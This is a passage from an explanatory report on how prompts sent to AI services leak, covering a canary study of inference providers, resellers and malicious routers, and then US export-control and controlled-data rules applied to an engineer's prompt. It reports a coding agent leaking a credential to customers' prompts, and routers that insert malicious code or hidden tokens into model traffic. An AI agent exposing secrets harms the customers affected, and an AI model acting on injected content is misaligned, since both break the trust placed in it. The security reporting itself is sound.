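The thieves tried some of the keys within hours. They listed the files in the accounts, searched for more passwords and tried to add users so they could get back in later. They made tens of thousands of calls to AWS, roughly a hundred or more per key. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because secrets sent to both turned up on the same rented server. On 1 November that attacker also started using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, to check which keys still worked. A company that waits a week after hearing of a breach to replace a leaked password is therefore probably too late.

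Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well. The providers were processing those requests alongside the planted prompts, which nothing marked as bait.

### Resellers and a Chinese laboratory

On one marketplace where sellers compete to run models, requests go to the cheapest offer. Sellers listed models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging, an ordinary feature, and read the incoming prompts without having to break in. Some of the cheap capacity ran on stolen keys, according to Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026), an article on a German AI news site about Dragos's research.

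The sellers appeared to be individuals using home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand, then tried several of the planted AWS keys. One of those keys had been sent through a different router, which was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. The turbine manufacturer could therefore have chosen a router carefully, never heard of the marketplace, and still had its process sheet read by the seller in France. Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so sellers could change prompts as well as read them.

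A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so the markings didn't visibly help. The same software also opened the links in prompts that Dragos sent to US companies hosting the laboratory's models, which means that information from those prompts had reached the laboratory too.

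Dragos's post did not name the laboratory, but The News International, in *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relayed a Reuters report that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax. OpenRouter had already emailed its users about MiniMax's models. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reported that the email warned that outsiders might be reading prompts and replies, and that someone had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, adds that the visits came on a schedule, regardless of which router carried the prompt. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software that keeps secrets out of prompts.

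*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax's security monitoring software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, logged them and automatically opened some of them. The company said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and had found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone else received the prompts or replies. It deleted the links and turned the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed.

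Dragos has evidence that seems to conflict with this account. Someone posted the secret link from one prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the prompt was sent. Within two minutes, three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so it concluded that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt.

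That conclusion may go too far. If the laboratory is MiniMax, it admits keeping a log of links. Someone looking into Dragos's complaint could have searched the log for those eight characters, found the full link and shown it to colleagues. It is harder to explain why a program on another company's cloud later tried to copy private code repositories that the prompts mentioned. This happened only with this laboratory's models. Reuters' report, as relayed in Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), describes the people or systems that opened the links only as unidentified parties.

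Either way, the customer has a problem. By MiniMax's own account, a company kept part of a request that the customer had asked it not to keep, and then acted on what it kept.

### What OpenRouter did, and what providers admitted

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model), and notified every customer who might be affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method so it can keep running such tests, and it wants assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status.

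OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. By 1 December it hadn't named the three providers it had dropped. Dragos hasn't named the three breached companies, and neither firm has said whether they are the same three. Customers who used OpenRouter in October therefore depend on its notice to know whether to worry.

Several providers have described incidents of their own. One of Together AI's coding agents published a password to a private store of customers' prompts while working on a public code project. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that staff had collected the samples for routine testing, with authorisation, and that an intruder downloaded them. The download included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. NEAR AI (2026) reported a separate break-in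 through a flaw in the open-source software that ran its models.

| Company | What happened | Requests affected | Would ZDR have protected them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An intruder downloaded stored prompt samples and searched them for credentials | Requests to three models, mostly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July | Probably, since the intruder took stored copies |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November | No |
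| Novita | A routing error sent some MiniMax requests on to MiniMax's own service | Novita gave no dates | Only if MiniMax had honoured it |
| MiniMax | Security software logged and opened links from forwarded requests | Some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones | No |
| NEAR AI | An intruder could watch requests on one server | Requests on that server on 8 November | No |

Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

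NEAR AI said that the intruder could have seen requests running in its confidential mode, which uses hardware enclaves. A flaw in the software inside an enclave can let an attacker in. The company found no sign that the intruder reached stored private chats or uploaded files, but the intruder did take account details of about 100 users and chat history from 18 agents on an older system outside the protected environment.

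A leak can also come from a company the customer has never dealt with. Fireworks AI hosts models for other businesses, and in November it disclosed its second security incident. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reported that the incident exposed customer data and some chats with Notion AI, the assistant in the Notion note-taking app. Notion AI users may well not have known that Fireworks was involved.

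### What the Dragos study can and can't show

If someone uses a canary, that is very strong evidence that the prompt containing it was read, because there is almost no innocent way to learn a secret that existed in one prompt. An unused canary is much weaker evidence that nobody read the prompt, since a thief who copied prompts without using them, or who wanted something other than passwords, would leave no trace. If the turbine manufacturer's process sheet had been in the stolen October traffic, a competitor could have read it and improved its own blades without being detected. The study therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how much unauthorized reading occurs.

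Dragos's sample can't be used to calculate a rate because the 2,000 routes aren't 2,000 providers, and many routes can end at the same company. Dragos also sampled heavily from routers and marketplaces, where a prompt passes through the most intermediaries. By default, OpenRouter can send requests to providers that may store data, unless the customer changes the setting. Prompts from a company that contracts directly with one model provider take a much shorter route.

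Dragos has not publicly accused the largest laboratories' direct services of leaking prompts to thieves. It describes the three breached companies as hosting providers and says that using a first-tier provider directly carries the least exposure available, which suggests that the three did not include any of those services. The closest it comes to an accusation is its report that an unnamed large US provider's systems were still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to the provider's search service. Search services routinely visit links, so this isn't evidence that a person read the prompt, but it does show that the provider kept the link far longer than the request needed.

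This does not show that direct services are safe, and they have leaked before. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and possibly the first message of a new one. OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. Both leaks were the provider's mistake, and customers could have limited their exposure only by sending less.

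The study implies that the turbine manufacturer can avoid the resellers and most of the unknown companies by buying directly, but it would still be exposed to the provider's own staff, systems and errors.

### Routers that steal on purpose

Dragos mostly found ordinary companies with intruders or bad habits. In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues, including a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked for routers that were themselves malicious. They tested 28 paid routers bought from online shops, including some on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, and 400 free ones shared in public communities.

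Nine of the 428 routers inserted malicious code into the replies they passed back, and only one of those nine was a paid service. Seventeen used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet they had set up as bait. The shares are small, about 2% for the malicious code and 4% for the credentials, but a company with a dozen developers each picking a free router would face a real risk. As in the Dragos study, these numbers are minimums, because a router that only read and saved prompts would have gone undetected.

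The sample came from the cheap end of the market and provides little evidence about large commercial routers. Cheap services still matter, particularly in China, where developers use them to reach foreign models that aren't officially sold there. Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about these relay platforms in June, amid fears of privacy breaches and illegal trade in data. An employee of a Western company could also use one, for example because it has a lower price or because a laboratory blocks their country.

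### Whether a model repeats what users told it

In 2023, Samsung feared that its code might reach other users, and many people still think of a prompt leak this way. The provider would train a new model on a customer's prompts, and the model would memorise some of them and later repeat them in an answer to a stranger.

Language models memorise some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some containing people's names and phone numbers. Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages from the ChatGPT of the time for about $200. Related work found that larger models memorise more, and that models are much more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data.

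Those passages came from text that the developers had gathered, largely from the web. No one has publicly documented a case of a model learning a business's confidential prompt in training and then repeating it to another customer.

The closest thing to a case of a model leaking prompts it was trained on is a warning at Amazon. Business Insider reported in January 2023 that a company lawyer, who had seen ChatGPT answers that closely matched existing Amazon material, had told staff not to share confidential information with it. But ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, and its training data stopped in 2021, so it almost certainly hadn't learned the material from Amazon employees' prompts. Public text or ordinary similarity is a better explanation.

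A lack of cases is only moderate evidence, because a company would need luck to find its own text in a stranger's chat and would then struggle to prove how it got there. Secrets do end up in training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and data. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells a scanner for such secrets, but a count of working credentials is fairly hard to inflate. The scan covered published datasets and did not test whether models repeat users' prompts, but it does suggest that the people who assemble training data often fail to clean it.

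A future model could reproduce the process sheet only if the provider trained on data from the account that sent it, so such a leak would most likely come through the engineer's personal account. Agents could make memorisation more likely, because their raw traffic would contain the sheet dozens of times, but developers usually remove duplicates before training, which would undo much of that effect. The manufacturer has more reason to worry that someone will read the sheet this month, at a breached host or a cheap reseller, than that a model will reproduce it next year.

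## How export and controlled-data rules define a disclosure

Dragos could prove that someone had read a prompt only when the reader used a planted secret. Under US export law, though, the turbine manufacturer may have exported its process sheet if a foreign colleague simply reads it on the engineer's monitor, even if no file leaves the building and nobody means any harm.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover dual-use items, which are mostly civilian products and know-how that could also serve a military purpose. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, cover defence articles such as missiles, fighter engines and many of their parts, and are stricter at nearly every step. A process sheet for an airliner's engine blades would normally fall under the EAR, and one for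 a fighter's blades under the ITAR.

### Which information the rules control

In the EAR, *technology* means information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. BIS's list of the technology it controls most closely includes methods of making cooled blades for gas turbine engines, but the control covers only the information responsible for the blade's special performance. On a production sheet, the casting temperatures and the layout of the cooling holes would probably qualify, while an instruction to wear gloves would not. Companies usually classify the whole document by its most sensitive line, because workers would have little use for a sheet with the temperatures removed.

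The ITAR equivalent is *technical data*, meaning information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. It includes blueprints, photographs and written instructions, but not principles commonly taught in schools or basic marketing descriptions of what a product is for.

Neither definition depends on a secrecy stamp. The sheet is controlled if its contents fit either one, even if the manufacturer wrote it with its own money and never showed it to the government.

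### Exports that never leave the country

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts sending an item out of the United States in any manner as an export, whether by shipping or email. It also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. For software, the deemed export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not the compiled program that a customer runs.

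A *foreign person* is roughly anyone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies not organised under US law, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, written for its researchers. An engineer on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person even after years at the plant, while a colleague with a green card isn't, even if they hold a foreign passport.

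A *release* can happen in two main ways under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*. A foreign person can inspect something in a way that reveals the technology, or can learn it in a spoken or written exchange. *Deemed Export*, a guide from SLAC, the US physics laboratory in California, lists reading a specification and some kinds of hands-on training as examples. So the turbine engineer could export the casting temperatures by reading them aloud in a meeting, even if nobody wrote them down or took them away.

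Seeing an item counts as a release only if it reveals controlled technology. When BIS adopted this wording in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily enough to release the technology for making it. A foreign visitor who walks past a tray of finished blades has probably learned nothing controlled, since the shape of a blade doesn't show how the foundry grew its metal as a single crystal. If the visitor reads a process sheet lying next to the tray, the company has probably released controlled technology.

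The University of Pittsburgh's guide explains that under the EAR a foreign person in the United States may operate controlled equipment without an export licence, but may need one to receive the technology behind it. For example, a manufacturer could let a foreign machinist run a controlled grinding machine, but might need a licence to show them the machine's design documents.

Using a password or decryption key to cause a release also requires the same permission as handing over the information directly. Someone who gives a foreign colleague the login to the engineering drive, knowing that the colleague will open the blade folder, therefore needs that permission.

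In *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), the rule that added a definition of release to the ITAR, the State Department confirmed that theoretical or potential access to data is not a release. A foreign colleague who has the login but never opens the folder has therefore not received a release. Once a foreign person opens the data, a release has occurred, and whoever provided the access is the exporter. This distinction is workable for a company with good access logs, but a company without them may be unable to show whether a release occurred.

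A deemed export isn't automatically illegal. Under the EAR, whether it needs a licence depends on the technology's classification and the person's country. Much ordinary industrial know-how needs no licence for most countries, but the most sensitive blade-making technology normally needs one for every country except Canada. Under the ITAR, the exporter needs State Department approval for almost any foreign person, with a few exemptions for close allies.

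### People with several nationalities

Suppose the manufacturer hires a metallurgist who was born in China, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in the United States on a temporary visa.

Under the EAR, the company looks only at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to a guide to the rule from Shipping Solutions, a supplier of export software. For the metallurgist that is Canada, so the metallurgist can read the airliner blade sheet without a licence. A British colleague would need one, even with no link to any country of concern to the US government.

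The ITAR produce the opposite result. A release of technical data counts as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to the text of § 120.50 reprinted by CustomsMobile. If the sheet is for a fighter engine, showing it to the metallurgist is an export to both Canada and China. The State Department normally refuses licences for China, which is on its list of proscribed countries, so the company would have to keep the sheet from the metallurgist, even if the metallurgist had given up Chinese citizenship decades ago.

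In 2016 the State Department consolidated an exemption for employees with several nationalities. It applies to foreign companies that already have approval to receive the data and that screen their staff. It doesn't cover an American employer's foreign staff in the United States.

Neither approach measures risk very well. The EAR rule is easy to apply, but a person can change how it treats them by acquiring a new passport. The ITAR rule prevents this by treating emigrants as though they might still be serving a government they left. The Commerce Department considered a stricter approach in 2005, after its inspector general recommended counting a person's country of birth, but dropped the idea the next year after companies and universities objected.

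### Published information and research

Information that is already public is outside both regimes. Under the EAR, information qualifies if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a website. BIS applies the same principle to encryption software, such as free apps posted online.

The regimes differ over who may make something public. Under the EAR, an owner can generally publish its own technology without government approval, though special rules apply to strong encryption and to files that let a machine make a gun. Under ITAR, the State Department's position is that a company needs approval before it puts technical data in the public domain. The turbine manufacturer's airliner blade process falls under the EAR, so export law would probably not stop the company from publishing it. The law's protection of this know-how therefore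 depends largely on companies wanting to keep it from competitors.

The second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and haven't accepted secrecy restrictions on. A university group can discuss such results with a foreign student without a licence. The ITAR version is narrower and applies to universities in the United States, while the EAR version can also apply to a company's laboratory.

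The exclusion covers only the research results, however. If the manufacturer hires a professor to study why blades crack, the professor can share the findings with the whole research group, provided the contract allows publication, but the process sheet that the manufacturer supplied for the study remains controlled. A clause letting the sponsor veto publication could remove the exclusion, although a short delay to check for trade secrets or file a patent is acceptable.

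### Encrypted transfer

Ordinary internet traffic and cloud storage routinely cross borders, which would make many companies exporters without knowing it. Commerce dealt with this in 2016 by excluding properly encrypted transfers, and State followed in 2020. The conditions, in the EAR text published by BIS and the ITAR text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, are strict:

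- The information must be unclassified.
- It must have end-to-end encryption. It stays encrypted all the way from the sender, or the sender's own protected network in the same country, to the intended recipient or theirs, and nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption must meet the government's FIPS 140-2 standard or its successors, or be comparably strong. The ITAR set AES-128, a widely used cipher, as the minimum.
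- The sender must not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo. JD Supra, a legal publisher, sets the two texts side by side, and the ITAR text also rules out deliberately sending the data to anyone in those places.

Data that merely passes through a country on its way across the internet doesn't count as stored there.

The manufacturer could use this exclusion to keep an encrypted backup of its blade files on a rented server in Ireland. As long as only the manufacturer holds the keys, the backup isn't an export, even if the server's Irish administrators can copy every encrypted file. The manufacturer can be both sender and recipient, so storing data for itself qualifies. If the hosting company also holds a key, the exclusion no longer applies, and the manufacturer has to ask who there could read the files and from where.

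An AI provider has to decrypt a prompt before its model can answer, so the exclusion for end-to-end encryption fits AI services badly. How the rules apply to a prompt also depends on who the provider is and who reads the text.

### Licences and technology control plans

An employer that wants to share controlled information with a foreign employee has to apply for a licence, naming the person, the technology and the reason. The government may attach conditions to the licence, often including a *technology control plan*. Employers can't easily overlook the question, because the visa petition for many skilled workers requires them to certify whether a licence is necessary.

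A technology control plan sets out in writing how an organisation will keep particular information from people who are not allowed to have it. A plan for the blade sheet would identify the files and name the engineers cleared to read them. It would require paper copies to be kept in a locked room and digital copies in a folder that logs every time a file is opened. It would also specify who checks those logs, what cleared staff may discuss in front of colleagues, and what happens to the copies when the project ends. Everyone on the list signs to confirm they have read the plan.

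These plans have no single official form, and universities commonly write one for each project that involves controlled information. Most of a plan is ordinary office administration. It is useful because who may see a document is decided before anyone asks, and a named person is responsible for that decision.

Plans tend to fail when work changes faster than they are updated, because the people who write them can't foresee every tool staff will use. Restricting a folder to eleven engineers protects the sheet inside only until one of them copies a table into a presentation.

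### Liability without fault

The government can impose civil penalties for an export violation without proving carelessness or intent. If the foreign colleague read the sheet and the company had no licence, the company is liable even if a software update changed the folder's permissions. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty per violation was about $375,000 under the EAR and about $1.27 million under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Criminal penalties require wilful conduct and can reach 20 years in prison.

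Liability without fault gives companies a strong reason to check permissions, but it could also tempt them to hide mistakes. The agencies counter this with *voluntary self-disclosure*, in which a company reports its own violation, explains how it happened and describes what it has changed. In return, it can expect a smaller penalty, and often none for a minor error. Under BIS's guidelines, disclosure can roughly halve the starting penalty. BIS announced in 2023 that deliberately not disclosing a significant violation would also count against a company.

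Self-disclosure is sometimes mandatory. Anyone who knows that ITAR technical data has gone to a proscribed country, such as China or Russia, must tell the State Department immediately.

The 2021 settlement with Honeywell, the US engineering group, shows how the system works for data like the turbine manufacturer's. Honeywell's purchasing staff sent engineering drawings of parts to suppliers to get quotations. The drawings showed the dimensions and layout of castings and finished components for military aircraft, gas turbine engines and other equipment. Some of the suppliers were in China, and others in Canada, Ireland, Mexico and Taiwan. Honeywell reported the exports itself and later disclosed similar ones. The State Department brought 34 charges, and Honeywell agreed to pay $13 million, of which the department suspended $5 million on condition that the company spend it on compliance.

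That is about $380,000 per charge, roughly a third of the maximum at the time. Honeywell's cooperation probably lowered the penalty, but its second disclosure shows that reporting a mistake doesn't fix the cause. The purchasing staff were getting prices in the normal way, not spying, much as the turbine engineer was tidying a document.

Criminal cases are rarer and depend on what the person knew. J. Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. Roth had argued that the work was university research, but the fundamental research exclusion did not apply because the Air Force contract restricted who could take part.

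### Controlled unclassified information

The US government has a separate system for protecting *controlled unclassified information* (CUI). This is information that the government creates or owns, or that a contractor creates or holds for it, and that a law or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. A 2010 executive order introduced the label to replace about a hundred agency markings, including "for official use only", which appeared on the documents that CISA's acting head put into ChatGPT.

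To make CUI easy to recognise, the agency that controls a document puts "CUI" at the top of each page, with a block naming the office responsible and any limits on who may receive it. Contractors still have to recognise and protect CUI that somebody forgot to label. Export-controlled information is one category of CUI, so if the manufacturer makes fighter blades under a defence contract, the process sheet may be both ITAR technical data and CUI.

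Companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the Defense Department must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most are basic security practices, such as limiting each user to the files they need, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and escorting visitors. Companies must also control CUI on publicly accessible systems and control connections to outside systems, and these two requirements cover much of what an employee might do with a chatbot.

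Contractors score themselves, starting at 110 points and subtracting one, three or five for each requirement they miss, so the lowest possible score is minus 203.

A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, makes this binding. Its rule on cloud services matters a great deal for AI. A contractor that uses an outside cloud service to store, process or transmit this information must ensure that the service meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, the middle of the three main levels in the government's programme for vetting cloud services. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting the information must report it within 72 hours. The clause passes the same duties down to subcontractors. Echelon Cyber, a security consultancy, said in July that the Pentagon's suspension of part of its certification programme had changed neither the standard nor the 72-hour deadline.

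### The certification programme

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors do what the clause requires. For years the government mostly took their word that they did. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation.

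CMMC has three levels. Level 1 applies 15 simple requirements to basic contract information, and Level 2 applies all 110 to CUI. Level 3 adds controls and a government-led assessment for programmes that sophisticated attackers are likely to target. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and lets companies assess themselves. Phase II would have begun a year later and would have required many companies with CUI to get an outside assessor's certificate before competing for contracts.

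The Department of War suspended CMMC Phase II on 13 July 2026, arguing in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contracting officers had to remove outside and Level 3 assessments from current solicitations and contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). A task force was to review the whole programme in 60 days.

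The programme was still in Phase I at the end of October, with no new date for Phase II. Under the requirements that remain, described in the Department of War's *About CMMC*, a contractor with CUI assesses itself every three years and affirms its compliance every year, and the government inspects a selected few. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security firm Hive Systems, says these include better CUI marking and possibly a narrower restart of Phase II, but cautions that they are options, not approved changes. *CMMC Updates*, from NCMBC, a North Carolina centre that helps local firms win military contracts, tracks a proposed rule that would put CUI duties into contracts across the whole government.

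Self-assessment still carries legal risk. A company that reports a false score can face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. Ramish and Prince (2026) warned in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the suspension could make such claims more likely. Their reasoning is sound, because contractors must now assess themselves without an outsider finding their mistakes first.

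Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites two cases, in which the defence contractor MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000. Both were liable for false certification, and the government didn't need to show a breach. MORSE had reported a score of 104, but a consultant later calculated minus 142. It had also let an outside company host its email without making sure the service met the FedRAMP standard, which was a violation whether or not anyone had read the messages.

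### Who may learn it, and where it may sit

Export law mainly concerns who could learn the information, while the CUI rules mainly concern where it is held and what protects it there. The process sheet could therefore be handled in a way that complies with either set of rules but violates the other.

| What happens to a sheet that falls under both systems | Export law | CUI rules |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer without a licence reads it on the company's approved system | Violation | Usually no violation, if the engineer needs it for the contract and no marking excludes foreign nationals |
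| A US citizen copies it to an unprotected home laptop | No export | Violation |
| The company stores it abroad, encrypted, and keeps the only keys | No export, if it meets all the conditions | Violation unless the cloud service meets the FedRAMP standard |
| The company emails it to an American supplier through an ordinary email service | No export, if only US persons in the United States can read it | Violation if the email service falls short |

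Approval under one system is therefore little evidence of compliance with the other. FedRAMP Moderate doesn't require a cloud service's staff to be US persons, so an approved service could still employ an administrator to whom the manufacturer can't legally show the sheet. Conversely, a service that hires only citizens could still fail to secure its computers.

The division isn't perfect. CUI rules can also restrict who reads the data, as when an agency marks it closed to foreign nationals, and the encryption exclusion in export law depends partly on where the data is. But CUI rules are easier to audit, because a company can usually detect a violation by inspecting its own systems. An export violation happens when a particular person learns something, and a company may struggle to find out whether that happened. The CUI approach can still reward good paperwork, however. Kirsten Davies, the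 department's chief information officer, conceded that "Compliance doesn't equal security", in remarks reported by DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

### Too much marked as controlled

Both systems depend on people correctly deciding what needs protection, and officials have an incentive to protect too much. They face no consequences for marking a harmless drawing as CUI, but may have to explain to investigators why they left a sensitive one unmarked.

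CSIS notes that excessive designation brings unnecessary systems and employees within the scope of an assessment. Prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, add to the burden by demanding Level 2 from small suppliers whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, in case it does later. When the department asked industry what was wrong with CMMC, it received more than 1,100 responses. According to DefenseScoop, the department's technology office named "inconsistent" government marking as a primary operational challenge.

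Over-marking also weakens protection. If half the drawings on the manufacturer's drive carry a CUI banner, the engineer learns to ignore it. Export law has a similar problem even without banners, because a company that can't afford to classify each document may treat all of them as controlled, or none.

### What compliance costs small firms

The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to about $594,000. According to CSIS, most of the gap arises because the Pentagon's figure assumes that the company already meets the 110 requirements, as it should have since 2017, and so leaves out new systems, security staff and repairs.

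How much the suspension helps small firms depends on whether the assessment or meeting the standard costs them more. If the assessment does, postponing it helps them a lot. If meeting the standard does, postponing the assessment saves the smaller part of the cost and mainly helps firms that weren't complying. The second seems more likely. In October, Federal News Network reported on the department's internal summaries of 997 responses. According to Hive Systems' account of that report, respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect, though some also named the assessors' fees.

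Small firms still have a fair complaint. A company bidding for its first defence contract would have to pay for everything before it had any defence income, while established rivals would already have spread the cost over earlier contracts. CSIS suggests loans or grants, which would deal with that problem while keeping the check.

The shortage of assessors was also a good practical reason to delay, whatever one thinks of the cost. By late 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. The Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside assessment, so each organisation would have had to complete about 830 assessments in every three-year cycle, or more than five a week.

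### Universities and foreign staff

Deemed exports trouble universities most, because their laboratories have many foreign students and their researchers are used to talking freely. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Someone who spends two years making blades does learn far more than someone who steals a drawing. Critics reply that citizenship is a poor test of who will pass the knowledge on. An advisory committee appointed by the Commerce Department concluded in 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it with something better suited to modern research, but the government kept the rule.

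There is little public evidence about how much leakage the rule prevents. Enforcement cases record violations, but not the transfers that companies prevented by restricting access to their drawings. The rule also does nothing about a citizen who sells secrets. The burden on foreign researchers is easier to see. They may wait months for a licence, be left out of meetings, or lose a project to a colleague of a different nationality.

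Employers can also apply export rules too strictly. US law forbids most employers from rejecting applicants because of their citizenship status, and export law doesn't require them to hire only citizens, since green-card holders and refugees also count as US persons. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens, partly because it had combined them with checks on who was allowed to work in the country. Employers have to ask about nationality to comply with export law, but using the answers to decide whom to hire can get them into legal trouble.

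## Whether a prompt counts as a disclosure in law

Lawmakers and judges developed the tests for export control, controlled government data, legal privilege and trade secrets before anyone sent documents to a language model. The four tests give different answers when lawyers apply them to the turbine engineer's request.

Suppose the engineer used the company's business account with an American provider on default terms. The provider keeps the prompt for 30 days, and its staff may read it if safety software flags it. The engineer attached the process sheet, and the agent added two earlier revisions and a related sheet so it could match their style.

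### What the engineer sent, and to whom

Export law applies to a prompt only if the prompt contains something the law covers. An airliner blade sheet with casting temperatures falls under the EAR. A military sheet is harder to classify, because the government has moved many military items from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of an entry on the Commerce list, reproduces controls on the technology for producing or repairing certain military gas turbine engines. A military blade sheet could therefore fall under either department's rules, and the company has to find out which.

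It has to do this for every document in the prompt, including those the agent chose. If the related sheet came from a fighter programme, a request to tidy an airliner document also sends ITAR data, and the stricter rules apply to that data.

Sending the sheet to an American provider that runs the model in the United States is not in itself an export. Both regimes treat a company organised under US law as a US person, and neither counts it as an export when someone in the United States sends controlled information to a US person in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a Commerce Department rule, says this holds "regardless of the means or route of the transmission", so it makes no difference if internet traffic from Ohio to Virginia passes through Canada.

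The answer changes if the company or the server is foreign. A prompt sent to a Chinese laboratory's service in China is an export to China even if nobody there reads it, because sending an item out of the country is enough. Likewise, a prompt is exported to Ireland if an American provider runs the model there. The manufacturer therefore needs the provider to promise to run the model in the United States, as well as store the data there.

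A foreign company with servers in the United States is a harder case, because the exclusion for domestic transfers doesn't apply when the recipient is a foreign person. Commerce's definition of a deemed export also covers "otherwise transferring" technology to a foreign person, and BIS kept those words in 2016 because a release is only one kind of transfer. The manufacturer might therefore have exported the technology by handing over the file, even if nobody opened it.

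A router can send a domestic transfer abroad without anyone at the manufacturer noticing. If the sheet had been in one of the requests that Novita misrouted to MiniMax, it would probably have gone to China, and officials would have had to work out which company along the route had exported it.

Travel causes a similar problem. If an engineer makes the same request from a hotel in Tokyo, the tidied sheet that comes back sends all the same temperatures out of the United States. The company would need a licence or an exception that covers the trip.

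### Why the encryption exclusion fails

On the ordinary reading, the exclusion for end-to-end encrypted data doesn't cover a prompt sent across a border under TLS. The exclusion requires that no third party have the means of decryption, and the provider needs those means to run the model.

Under the ITAR, a lawyer could not avoid this by arguing that a provider abroad is the intended recipient rather than a third party, and that TLS therefore protects the sheet all the way to its recipient. eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* requires the intended recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to have the data.

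The EAR text has no such sentence, so the argument is easier to make there. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the condition in 2016, it said the purpose was to keep readable text from anyone except the sender's organisation and the recipient. It gave "external service providers" as an example of those excluded, and an AI provider fits that description well.

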